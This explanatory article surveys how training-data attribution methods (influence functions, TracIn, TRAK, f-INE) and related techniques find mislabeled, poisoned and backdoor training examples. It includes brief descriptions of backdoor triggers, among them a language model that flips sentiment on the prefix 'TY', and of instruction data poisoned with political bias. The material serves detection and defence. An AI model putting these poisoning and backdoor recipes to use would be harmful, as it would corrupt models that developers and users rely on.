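# Detecting mislabeled, poisoned and backdoor training examples through attribution

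## Kinds of bad training data and the scores used to find them

A machine-learning model learns its behavior from training examples, and any large set of examples contains some bad ones. Annotators mislabel images, web scrapers collect junk, and occasionally someone inserts examples to make the model misbehave. Nobody can check millions of examples by hand, but training-data attribution methods can help developers choose which to check first. These methods estimate how much each example contributed to a particular model behavior, and developers can rank the examples by those estimates. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions, the best known of these methods, from statistics into deep learning and used them to repair a mislabeled dataset.

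How well this works depends a good deal on what is wrong with the data.

### Label errors, outliers, poisons and backdoors

A label error is an example whose input is fine but whose label is wrong. In *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) point to real label errors in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where two images labeled "3" look more like a malformed 8. An outlier is an example unlike the rest of the data, whatever its label. They also found a "2" in MNIST so hard to read that it might be a 1 or a stray pen stroke. The two categories are not sharply separated, since nobody can tell whether the label on such an image is wrong.

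A poison is a training example that an attacker has inserted or altered to change the trained model's behavior. *f-INE* (2025) adds biased instructions about Joe Biden or abortion to a dataset for teaching language models to follow instructions, and a model fine-tuned on the mixture learns the bias.

Many poisons carry wrong labels, and an ordinary search for label errors may catch them. A clean-label poison is harder to find because its label looks correct to a human. Koh and Liang made such poisons for a classifier that tells dogs from fish. They changed the pixels of one of the 1,800 training images, too slightly for anyone to see, and kept its label. This flipped the model's answer on a chosen test image in 335 of 591 attempts.

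A backdoor is a behavior that a model learns from poisoned training examples and that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular pattern or phrase. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) describes an example using CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. A 3×3 black-and-white grid is stamped on the bottom-right corner of 1% of the photographs, and each stamped photograph's label is changed to the next class. The trained model then misclassifies nearly every test image that has the grid, while its accuracy on clean images does not change. In text, the trigger can be a word. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a language model that answers with a different sentiment whenever the prompt begins with "TY". Ordinary testing will miss a backdoor unless the test inputs happen to include the trigger.

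### What an attribution score estimates

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that takes an example of interest and a training set and returns one number for each training example, its importance to the model's output on the example of interest. Importance is most naturally defined counterfactually, as the change in that output when the model is retrained without the training example. Measuring this for a million training examples would take a million extra training runs, so every practical method approximates it.

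Measuring how a training example affects a model also involves several decisions. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates them into the behavior to measure, the intervention on the example (such as removing it or giving it more weight), and the process that turns the intervention into a new model. In a logistic regression small enough to compute each quantity exactly, the ranking of training examples by the effect of one extra gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the ranking by the effect of reaching a new optimum. Two attribution scores can therefore disagree because they estimate different effects, even if neither is a bad approximation.

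An influence function estimates the effect of removing or reweighting an example without retraining. Write $L(z,\theta)$ for the loss, the penalty for error, of a model with parameters $\theta$ on an example $z$, and suppose that training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the average loss over $n$ examples. Now add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to one training example $z$. The minimum shifts a little. The gradient $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$ gives the direction in which $z$ pushes. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, gives the resistance that the data as a whole put up in each direction. At the new minimum the push and the resistance balance, and from this it follows that

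$$\frac{d\hat\theta}{d\epsilon} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the loss on a test example gives the effect on that test example. With the sign set so that a positive score marks a helpful training example, the influence function is

$$\mathrm{IF}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \nabla L(z_{\text{test}},\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta),$$

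that is, test gradient times inverse Hessian times training gradient. Removing $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$, so the formula predicts that the test loss will rise by about $\mathrm{IF}/n$ if $z$ goes. This is the sign convention of Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*. Koh and Liang keep a minus sign in front, so in their paper it is the harmful examples that score positive. Anyone who takes a ranking from one paper and code from another should check this.

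The Hessian takes the most computation. For a model with $p$ parameters it has $p^2$ entries, and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations. Koh and Liang avoided this with LiSSA, an iterative procedure that approximates the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient without forming the matrix, though it can need thousands of steps. EK-FAC replaces the curvature matrix of each layer with a product of two much smaller matrices and then corrects its eigenvalues. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used it to compute influences in language models of up to 52 billion parameters. TRAK treats the network as a logistic regression on its own gradients, compresses those gradients by random projection, and needs only a handful of trained models. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), a theoretical analysis,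 shows that when the compression is too severe, the scores of influential examples can fall to the level of unrelated ones.

TracIn starts from a different question. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, ask how much the loss on a test example fell, over the whole of training, in the steps that used a given training example. If each step used one example, the answer would be a plain sum of loss changes, and the sums for all training examples would add up exactly to the total fall in test loss. Real training uses batches, and nobody stores the parameters at every step. The practical version therefore approximates each loss change by a product of gradients and adds these up over $k$ saved checkpoints $w_1,\dots,w_k$ with step sizes $\eta_i$:

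$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla L(z, w_i)\cdot \nabla L(z_{\text{test}}, w_i).$$

TracIn uses no Hessian and does not assume that training reached a minimum. It scores an example by the steps in which training used it, rather than by the effect of deleting it. This difference matters most when the training set contains near copies. Deleting one of a hundred nearly identical poisons changes almost nothing because the other ninety-nine remain, so a method that estimates the effect of deletion will correctly give each of them a score close to zero. This is a group effect, meaning influence that many similar examples have together but that does not show when a method scores them one at a time. Garima and colleagues count this as an argument for TracIn, which still gives each copy credit.

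In both formulas nothing prevents the two examples from being the same one. Putting the training example on both sides gives its self-influence, the estimated effect of the example on the model's loss on that very example:

$$\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \lVert \nabla L(z, w_i)\rVert^2 .$$

A correctly labeled 7 hardly affects the model's prediction on itself, because the model can learn the label from thousands of other 7s. Few other examples support labeling a 7 as "1", so if the model predicts that label for a mislabeled 7, it does so because that example was in the training set, and the example's self-influence is high. Outliers score high for the same reason. The formulas also have a weakness called the low-loss penalty. An example that the model fits easily has a small gradient and so gets a low score, even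 if it is poisoned.

Influence scores predict the effects of retraining more accurately for simple models than for modern networks. For logistic regression on MNIST, Koh and Liang found that predicted changes in loss closely matched the changes after actual retraining. They reported a correlation of 0.86 for a small convolutional network, but Mucsányi and colleagues question this second result because the points fall into two clusters, with little correlation within each. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that influence functions match retraining poorly for modern networks, and say that they instead approximate a more local response around the trained parameters. For language models, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

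That would be damaging if the aim were to predict the outcome of retraining, but a detector only has to put bad examples near the top of a list, and a rather crude score can do that. In one comparison that Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce, a method that compressed gradients with a random matrix and ignored curvature was slightly better at finding mislabeled MNIST digits than one that kept the most important directions of the Hessian.

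### Choosing a score by what is already known

In practice the choice of score depends mainly on what the developer has in hand before the search begins.

When a developer has a dataset and a model but no known failure, there is no test example to put into the formulas. Self-influence is then the obvious choice, since it needs only the training data. Some alternatives don't use attribution, such as confident learning, which looks for label errors in held-out predicted probabilities. Self-influence looks for isolated examples, so it can miss a few hundred poisons that share a trigger. To find those, a developer can look for groups of training examples that push the model in the same unusual direction.

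With a small trusted set, a few thousand examples whose labels somebody has verified, a developer can estimate which training examples harm the model's performance on that set. Li and colleagues did this with 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, some with randomly corrupted labels, and a trusted set of 5,000 other images, 500 per class. The results depended heavily on how they measured performance on the trusted images. When TracIn scored training examples by their effect on the loss, removing the worst-ranked 10% and retraining raised test accuracy by 1.06 percentage points. Scoring them by their effect on the logit of the correct class (the model's raw output for that class, before it becomes a probability) increased the gain to 3.20 points. With LiSSA, however, the logit was worse than the loss for finding mislabeled images. A trusted set can only expose harm to behavior that it covers. A set of clean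 images can therefore miss a backdoor, because a backdoored model performs normally on them.

In the third situation, something has already gone wrong, and the developer has one or more test inputs on which the attack worked. A single prompt that sets off a backdoor is enough. The score to use is then test influence, the estimated effect of each training example on the model's loss on that input. Koh and Liang give an example that involves no attacker. They trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital, after removing all but four of the children under ten from the training data. Three of those four had been readmitted. The model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. When they computed test influence for one of these mistakes, the four children in the training data were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next example.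 None of the four records was false. Test influence finds the examples responsible for an output, but someone still has to judge whether those examples are bad.

### Measuring a detector when bad data are rare

To test a detector, researchers usually corrupt a clean dataset so that they know which examples are bad. Recall, which some papers call the true positive rate, is the share of all bad examples that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are bad. The false-positive rate is the share of good examples that the detector flags. When bad data are rare, a detector can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision, because the good examples it flags can outnumber the bad ones.

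Take 50,000 training examples of which 500 are bad, the proportion in the CIFAR-10 backdoor with the corner grid. A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate sounds excellent. It flags 475 of the 500 bad examples. It also flags 5% of the 49,500 good ones, which is 2,475. Of the 2,950 flagged examples, only about 16% are bad. The same detector looks much better on a dirtier dataset:

| Bad examples among 50,000 | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged | Precision |
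|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (20%) | 9,500 | 2,000 | 83% |
| 5,000 (10%) | 4,750 | 2,250 | 68% |
| 500 (1%) | 475 | 2,475 | 16% |
| 50 (0.1%) | about 48 | about 2,500 | 2% |

The detector would need a false-positive rate below 1% to reach even 50% precision with 500 bad examples. This is a reason to be careful with published results, because Koh and Liang, Garima and colleagues, and Zhu and Cangelosi all corrupted 10% of the labels in their tests, while an attacker may need far fewer bad examples. Precision of 16% can still be useful, since a human inspector has 2,950 images to check instead of 50,000, and a developer who deletes everything flagged loses only 5% of the good data.

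Attribution methods produce a ranking, whose precision and recall depend on the cut-off. Two measures summarize performance across all cut-offs. AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad example ranks above a randomly chosen good one, so a random ranking gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. AUPRC is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall; many papers report a similar measure, average precision. A perfect ranking gets an AUPRC of 1, but a random one gets roughly the share of bad examples in the data. In Li and colleagues' experiments with 20% label noise, random ranking had an AUPRC of 0.198. With 1% bad data it would be about 0.01, so an AUPRC is hard to interpret without knowing the share of bad examples.

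AUPRC is more informative than AUROC when bad examples are rare, because AUROC ignores how many good examples the false-positive rate is computed over. The detector in the table, treated as a yes/no flag, has an AUROC of 0.95 in every row. In the MNIST comparison that Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce, a crude method that keeps 100 randomly selected entries of each gradient scores 91.8% on AUROC but only 72.6% on average precision.

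AUROC can also make a useful ranking look worthless. When Li and colleagues ran TracIn with the loss on their trusted images, its AUROC was 0.501, about chance. Yet 81% of the examples in the top 1% of its list were mislabeled. The rest of the ranking was poor, but the list would still have helped someone with time to inspect only a few hundred images. For this reason, many papers also report precision at a fixed depth, such as the top 1% or 10% of the list.

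A deliberate attack also calls for measuring the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted inputs, such as prompts that contain the trigger, on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Even 95% recall leaves 25 of 500 poisons in the data, and a developer can't determine from the number of flagged examples whether 25 are enough to keep a backdoor working. Li and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model that succeeded on 80.9% of the prompts meant to trigger it. Removing the 10% of training examples ranked highest by their best-performing score reduced this to about 5%, with little change in accuracy on clean questions.

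## Using self-influence to find wrong labels and outliers

In 2017, Koh and Liang described a procedure for finding wrong labels with self-influence. Later papers have mostly kept the procedure but changed the score.

1. Train the model on the data as they are, wrong labels included.
2. Compute the self-influence of every training example.
3. Sort the examples from highest to lowest.
4. Have people inspect the list from the top, correcting the labels that are wrong and leaving the others alone.
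5. Stop when the budget runs out or wrong labels become scarce, and retrain on the corrected data.

Calculating self-influence for a whole training set can take a lot of computation. Scoring the set against one test input needs only one inverse-Hessian product, because the test gradient stays the same throughout. Self-influence uses each example's own gradient on both sides of the formula, so 50,000 examples need 50,000 such products. Researchers reduce this work by using only the last layer, whose Hessian is often small enough to invert once, or by using EK-FAC. TracIn doesn't use inverse-Hessian products and needs only the length of each example's gradient at each checkpoint.

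### Squared residual times leverage

For logistic regression, a short derivation shows what puts an example at the top of the list. Let $x$ be the input features, $y$ the label (0 or 1) and $p$ the probability that the model gives to label 1. The gradient of the loss on this example is $(p-y)\,x$, and the Hessian is

$$H = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^{\top}.$$

Putting the same gradient on both sides of the influence function gives

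$$\mathrm{IF}(z,z) = (p-y)^2 \; x^{\top}H^{-1}x .$$

The first factor is the square of the residual, the gap between the prediction and the label. The second is the leverage of the input (statisticians usually scale it a little differently), which does not depend on the label. Leverage is high when the input has features that few other training examples share, because the rest of the data then do little to constrain the model on those features.

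Suppose a spam email is labeled legitimate. The model gives it a 95% probability of being spam, so its residual is 0.95. A correctly labeled email of an equally common kind has a residual of 0.05. A third email is correctly labeled but unusual, with four times the leverage of either of the others, and the model gives it about a 50% probability of being spam.

| Email | Residual | Relative leverage | Self-influence |
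|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, typical | 0.05 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| Flipped label, typical | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9025 |
| Correct label, atypical | 0.50 | 4 | 1.0000 |

The email with the flipped label scores 361 times as high as the typical correct one, which is why the method works. But the atypical email, which has nothing wrong with it, scores higher than both.

Training loss would have ranked these emails better, because it depends only on the residual. It is about 3.0 for the flipped email and 0.7 for the atypical one. But in Koh and Liang's original test, self-influence was a better guide to flipped labels than training loss or a random order. They took 4,147 training emails from the Enron spam dataset, flipped a random 10% of the labels and trained a logistic regression on the words in each email. They then simulated an inspector who worked down each ranking and corrected every flipped label,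 and they repeated the test 40 times with different flips.

A likely reason is that an example with high leverage pulls the model toward its own label. If a mislabeled email is full of words that occur nowhere else, the model can fit the wrong label by adjusting the weights of those words, without making its other predictions much worse. The loss on that email is then low, so a ranking by loss misses it. Multiplying by leverage partly corrects for this.

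### When the network memorizes the wrong label

The correction stops working if the model fits the wrong label very closely, as large networks often do. Garima and colleagues trained a ResNet-56, a deep convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 after changing 10% of the labels. It reached 99.6% accuracy on its training set, counting the wrong labels as correct, so it must have learned at least 96% of them.

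Say that training has brought the residual of a flipped example down from 0.95 to 0.02. Its square is now 0.0004, below the 0.0025 of the typical correct email in the table. High leverage can't rescue the score. The example itself contributes $p(1-p)\,xx^{\top}/n$ to the Hessian, which limits how large its own leverage can get. Writing $r$ for the size of the residual, the limit works out as

$$\frac{\mathrm{IF}(z,z)}{n} \le \frac{r}{1-r}.$$

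The left side is the predicted rise in the example's loss from removing it from the training set. For $r = 0.02$, the prediction can't exceed about 0.02. If retraining without the example would return its residual to 0.95, the real rise is close to 3, more than 140 times the largest value the formula allows. This low-loss penalty arises because the influence function depends only on how the loss behaves very close to the trained parameters, where the loss on a memorized example is flat.

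TracIn suffers less because it also uses checkpoints from before the network memorized the label. In the last layer of a classifier, the gradient is again a residual multiplied by the features coming into that layer. TracIn self-influence therefore adds up squared residuals over training, weighted by the size of the features and the learning rate. With those weights held equal, the scores might develop like this:

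| Checkpoint | Flipped: residual | Flipped: squared | Correct: residual | Correct: squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.95 | 0.9025 | 0.30 | 0.0900 |
| Middle | 0.60 | 0.3600 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Final | 0.02 | 0.0004 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| Sum | | 1.2629 | | 0.0950 |

At the final checkpoint alone, the correct example ranks higher. Over all three, the flipped one scores 13 times as high.

Garima and colleagues' 2020 test on CIFAR-10 matched this expectation. They ranked the images by TracIn scores computed on the last layer, using every 30th checkpoint. The first 20% of the ranking (10,000 images) contained more than 80% of the 5,000 wrong labels. Two other attribution methods each found fewer than half in the first 20% of their rankings: representer points, and influence functions computed on the last layer of the trained network with an exact inverse Hessian.

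The choice of checkpoint affects which labeling errors are found. In the top tenth of the ranking, the 30th checkpoint revealed more mislabeled deer and frogs, while the 150th revealed more mislabeled trucks, probably because the network learns different classes at different times. In a separate test on MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of training approximated the full TracIn score better than the last one did. Saving only the final model therefore discards much of the information this method uses.

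### Variation between training runs

Scores also depend on incidental details of training, such as the random seed. In an MNIST example from *f-INE*, two training runs used the same images and differed only in the order of the first two images of a "1". One of these images got a high influence score in the run that used it earlier and a much lower score in the other. In tests with several seeds, influence functions, TracIn and TRAK each selected rather different sets of influential examples from seed to seed.

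An average over many runs doesn't show how reliably removing an example helps. Suppose removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by a full point in one run out of ten and otherwise does nothing. The average effect is the same, but someone who retrains only once should prefer to remove the first.

The f-INE method treats influence as a hypothesis test. After each epoch (one pass through the data), it measures how well the gradient of a batch containing the example aligns with the gradient of the example under study, which for self-influence is the same example. It repeats the measurement for a batch without the example. At the end there are two collections of numbers, and the influence score $\mu$ expresses how easy they are to tell apart:

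$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the two error rates of a threshold used to separate the two collections, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the threshold gets 16% wrong on each side, $\mu$ is about 2, the same as for two bell curves with centers two standard deviations apart. The method tries all thresholds and keeps the largest $\mu$. The developer needs to run training only once, but the method also trains an auxiliary model to cancel out trends shared by both collections.

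On MNIST with a random 20% of labels wrong, f-INE's recall was only 0.05% higher than TracIn's. It beat influence functions by 3.83% on average and TRAK by 13.85%. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, it again matched TracIn and beat influence functions by 14.04% and TRAK by 10.21%. The variance of its recall over three runs was 0.01, compared with 0.02 for TracIn. f-INE's added complexity therefore gives slightly steadier results than TracIn but finds hardly any more wrong labels.

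### Weighting the layers

Most gradient-based scores weight all parameters equally or weight them using an approximate Hessian. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, instead learn one weight for each group of parameters, such as a layer. They start from an existing method's ranking and provisionally treat its top examples as correctly chosen. They then adjust the weights to raise the average score of these examples relative to the overall size of the scores, updating the list of top examples as they go. Learning the weights requires no information about which labels are wrong.

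The experiment tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on 50,000 ImageNet photographs with 10% of the labels deliberately corrupted. The table gives the AUROC of self-influence.

| Score | ResNet-18 | ResNet-18, learned weights | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.544 | 0.615 | 0.713 | 0.836 |
| TRAK | 0.597 | 0.677 | 0.801 | 0.835 |

The weights help in every case, but the change of network matters as much. Without the weights, TracIn on the ResNet-18 is barely better than chance, which is surprising given its success on CIFAR-10. Two differences may explain this. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a 50,000-image subset has only about 50 images per class, and many correctly labeled images will have few others like them. Also, Li, Le and colleagues give a simplified TracIn formula that uses the gradients at one set of parameters, whereas Garima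 and colleagues summed over several checkpoints.

### Scoring examples by the harm they do to others

Because of the group effect, self-influence can miss a mistake that an annotator makes repeatedly. *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions* (Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli, 2026) studies errors of this kind. It computes each training example's average influence on the test images that the model gets wrong, rather than its self-influence.

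Their first dataset contains the 4s and 9s from MNIST, with a random 20% of the 9s relabeled as 4s. They trained a small convolutional network on it and kept only the diagonal of the Hessian, which makes it trivial to invert. At one threshold, the score flagged almost 90% of the flipped labels and only 0.40% of the others. That is roughly 1,070 wrong labels and 42 correct ones, or a precision of about 96%. They could see which threshold worked because they had flipped the labels themselves, whereas a developer would have to choose one without knowing which labels were wrong.

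The second dataset was CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, and the task was to recognize pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of the positive labels to negative and used a ResNet-18 with the full Hessian of its last layer. The mislabeled X-rays consistently had higher influence scores than the rest. This is encouraging for medical data, but a radiologist can't determine how many images to check from a difference in typical scores. The approach also needs a test set with reliable labels, because a correct prediction on a mislabeled test image would count as a mistake and be wrongly attributed to good training data.

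Averaging influence over many reference examples introduces noise of its own. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2023) found in *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* that gradients of examples from different classes are nearly perpendicular. A clean example therefore usually has little influence on other classes, and any larger influence is about as likely to be harmful as helpful. Within a class, clean examples almost always help one another. A mislabeled example is most harmful to its true class.

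One method scores each training example against a separate clean reference set for each class and keeps the lowest, most harmful score. Suppose a 7 mislabeled as a "1" scores −0.9 on the real 7s and near zero on the other nine digits. Its average over the ten classes is about −0.09, which could easily be noise, but its minimum is still −0.9. Taking the minimum also doesn't require knowing beforehand that the digit is a 7.

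The experiments used BERT, a language model, and CodeBERT, a similar model trained on code, on several text and code datasets with randomly changed labels. Scoring by class made error detection more accurate and reduced its variance for influence functions, TracIn and plain gradient products. It did not help cosine similarity, which divides out the length of both gradients. Wrong labels tend to produce long gradients, so this division removes part of the signal. Ranking within each class may also be useful for self-influence, since it would at least stop one difficult class from filling the top of the list, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

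### Why the results conflict

In *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024) found that plain influence functions performed much worse. They trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, after assigning 20% of them to random classes. Finding about 80% of the wrong labels required checking 75% of the images in order of self-influence, compared with 80% in random order, so the ranking was almost useless.

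Ko and colleagues' own method, Forward-INF, takes several steps that raise the model's loss on an example and measures the increase. Because the steps are finite, they can move the model out of the flat region around a memorized example. Ko and colleagues argue that the loss rises less for a correctly labeled example because similar examples support its label. They report finding over 80% of the wrong labels within the first 300 images checked. That figure calls for some caution, because 400 images were relabeled and 300 checks can find at most 75% of them. It is possible only if the random assignment left some images in their original class, as it would for about 40 of them if all ten classes were eligible.

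Ko and colleagues attribute the failure of influence functions to gradient length. A mislabeled example's gradient may point in an unusual direction, but self-influence mostly measures the gradient's length, which by the end of training can be shorter than for clean examples. The derivation above supports this. Once a network is confident about every example, the terms $p_i(1-p_i)$ in the Hessian are all close to zero. The matrix is then mainly damping, a constant that software adds to the diagonal to make it invertible, and the score reduces to squared gradient length. The f-INE results are also consistent with this explanation. Influence functions were only slightly behind on MNIST and much further behind on CIFAR-10, where networks have to memorize more (though the two experiments differ in other ways too). A set of 2,000 images makes detection even harder, because there are only about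 200 per class and correct examples are more isolated.

Poor approximations of the inverse Hessian can also distort self-influence scores. LiSSA, for example, converges slowly in directions of low curvature. According to the error formula that Zhu and Cangelosi derive, if the curvature times the step size in some direction is 0.001, 37% of the answer in that direction is still missing after 1,000 steps. Unusual examples get their leverage in these low-curvature directions, so stopping early lowers the scores of outliers in particular.

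However, more LiSSA steps can make influence estimates worse. Ko and colleagues tested whether influence functions could find the exact copy of an image in the CIFAR-10 training set. The copy ranked first in 30% of cases with 100 steps, 45% with 1,000 and none with 10,000. They attribute the failure to a convergence condition that large networks rarely meet, which lets errors accumulate. EK-FAC does not iterate this way. Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that it is more accurate for large models, but their analysis assumes that its eigenvectors of the curvature matrix are exact.

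The papers also made their wrong labels in different ways.

| Experiment | Data | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang | Enron emails | Random 10% flipped |
| Garima and colleagues | CIFAR-10, MNIST | 10% changed to the wrong class that a clean model rated highest |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Text and code | Random examples or phrases changed to another class |
| Ko and colleagues | 2,000 CIFAR-10 images | 20% assigned to random classes |
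| *f-INE* | MNIST, CIFAR-10 | Random 20% changed |
| Li, Le and colleagues | 50,000 ImageNet images | 10% corrupted |
| Jørgensen and colleagues | MNIST 4s and 9s, CheXpert | 20% of one class changed to the other |

All of these errors are synthetic, and most are random. A random flip can relabel a truck as a frog, which produces a large residual early in training. Human annotators are more likely to confuse a cat with a dog, where the model gives the right answer a lower probability and the residual is smaller. Recall is therefore probably higher on random flips than on real mistakes. Garima and colleagues' flips are closer to real mistakes, since they chose the wrong labels that a trained model scored as most likely. Jørgensen and colleagues imitate a bias against one class, but they flipped examples within that class at random, while a real annotator would mostly mislabel the difficult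 ones.

### Outliers, and rare examples that are correct

The procedure needs a loss but not a class label, so it can also help find anomalies in unlabeled data. A developer could train a network to reconstruct its inputs, then rank the inputs by their self-influence on the reconstruction error. An input with few others like it should rank high, unless the network has learned to reproduce it almost perfectly. Garima and colleagues point out that their formula is also valid for an example not used in training. It then estimates the effect the example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint.

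This sensitivity to outliers is a problem for someone cleaning labels. In Koh and Liang's dog and fish classifier, one training photograph contains both animals, and the model's confidence in its label was only 77%, while the next lowest was 90%. Since they trained only the top layer, the logistic-regression formula applies, and the residuals are 0.23 and 0.10. At equal leverage, the photograph would have more than five times the self-influence of any other training image. Its label is not an error, though an inspector could reasonably either keep the photograph or remove it as ambiguous.

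Other examples near the top may be valuable because they are rare. Ko and colleagues draw on work by Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang, who retrained networks many times to find pairs of images in which memorizing the training image was important for predicting the test image's label. The strongest pairs were near duplicates. Deleting such a training image would remove the main support for a correct prediction. Yet its self-influence is high because little else in the data supports its label, which is also why an example with a flipped label has high self-influence.

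The experiments in this section give little evidence of how often this happens, because they count how many planted errors rank near the top of the list and treat every other example there as a false alarm. The damage may not show up in test accuracy either. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, deleting the four correct records of young children would leave the model with no training data for that age group, but overall accuracy would hardly change because so few of the 20,000 patients are children. A developer who deletes flagged examples automatically should at least count the deletions by class and by any known subgroup, and have someone review the groups that lose the most.

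## Comparing self-influence with confident learning and training dynamics

Several other methods look for wrong labels without estimating influence. Like self-influence, they rely on the fact that the rest of the data give a wrong label little support, but they use a model's predictions or internal features instead of its gradients. Most are simpler to run, so a developer who only wants to clean labels has little reason to choose self-influence unless it finds more errors or takes less computation.

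### Confident learning

A network that has memorized a wrong label predicts that label, so its predictions on its own training set are of little help in finding wrong labels. Confident learning, which Curtis Northcutt, Lu Jiang and Isaac Chuang published in 2021, uses only predictions on examples the model did not see in training.

1. Split the training set into several parts, or folds. Train a model on all but one of them and record its class probabilities for the examples in the remaining fold. Repeat until every example has held-out probabilities.
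2. For each class, set a threshold equal to the average held-out probability of that class among the examples labeled with it.
3. For each example, find the classes whose probability reaches their threshold. The most probable of these is the example's likely label. If no class qualifies, leave the example out of the count.
4. Make a table of given labels against likely labels, and scale each row up to the full number of examples with that given label.
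5. Use the table to decide how many examples to remove, and remove the most suspicious ones.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for cat and 0.7 for dog, and an image labeled dog has a probability of 0.85 for cat. Its probability for dog is at most 0.15, so only cat reaches its threshold, and the image enters the table as "labeled dog, likely cat". If its probability for cat were 0.75, the image would not be counted, even though the model would still predict cat. The thresholds differ because the models are generally less confident about dogs. A threshold of 0.8 for both classes would exclude many ordinary dogs from the count.

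With 1,000 images of each label, the table might look like this:

| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog | Left out | Estimated wrong labels after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 760 | 40 | 200 | 50 |
| Dog | 90 | 810 | 100 | 100 |

*Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) describes the two main rules for the last step. Pruning by class removes the 100 images labeled dog that have the lowest probability for dog. Pruning by noise rate removes the 100 with the largest gap between the probabilities for cat and dog, which is 0.70 for the image above. Both rules pick the same images when there are two classes, but they can differ when there are more. For example, an image labeled dog might have a probability of 0.05 for dog, with the rest spread thinly over ten other animals. Such an image may just be hard to recognize. Pruning by class would probably remove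 it, but pruning by noise rate probably wouldn't. A cautious developer can remove only the images that both rules select.

Holding examples out stops a model from memorizing their labels, but the model still learns from wrong labels in the other folds. Pellegrino and colleagues try to limit this by changing the loss function. After one epoch of ordinary training, one of their losses ignores every example whose label the model assigns a probability below a cut-off. They report better error detection than with existing robust losses in nearly all their experiments.

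### Margins, forgetting and loss

Networks usually learn common patterns first and memorize exceptions later. Methods based on training dynamics use this delay and need only one training run.

The area under the margin, which Geoff Pleiss and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares the logit of an example's given label $y$ with the highest logit of any other class. It averages the difference over $T$ epochs:

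$$\mathrm{AUM}(x,y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big( z_y^{(t)}(x) - \max_{c\neq y} z_c^{(t)}(x)\Big).$$

A mislabeled image might have margins of −4, −1 and 2 at three points in training, while a correctly labeled image might have margins of 1, 4 and 5. Both margins are positive at the end, but their averages are −1 and 3.3.

Pleiss and colleagues choose a cut-off by moving a small random share of the examples into an invented extra class, so their labels are certainly wrong. The method flags any other example whose score falls below the 99th percentile of this group's scores. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* that this assumes the invented errors behave like the real ones. An annotator's confusion of wolves with coyotes may be much easier for a network to learn than a meaningless class.

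An example's forgetting count is the number of times the model's prediction on it switches from right to wrong during training, where "right" means matching the given label. A mislabeled example that the model repeatedly learns and forgets gets a high count, but one that the model never fits gets a count of zero and has to be handled separately.

The simplest method ranks examples by their loss under either the final model or an earlier checkpoint. The choice between them matters a great deal.

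George and colleagues describe most of these methods as taking a measurement on a trained model, repeating it over several models or checkpoints, and combining the results. In this scheme, TracIn and the area under the margin are closely related because both add up a measurement during training that depends on how poorly the model fits the given label. They should therefore often flag the same examples as suspicious.

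### The vote of the nearest neighbors

Another approach compares an example with the ones most similar to it. A network turns each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the method finds the ten or so training examples with the closest features. If most of them have a different label, the method flags the example. (Some backdoor filters also use such features, but to look for unusual clusters.)

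The result depends on which model supplies the features. If that model was trained on the wrong labels, it may have memorized them and given a cat mislabeled as a dog features similar to those of real dogs. SimiFeat, a published version of the method, avoids this by using a separate pretrained network. This works only if the network's features group the images by their true classes, which is less likely for specialized data such as medical scans.

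### Comparisons from 2024 and 2025

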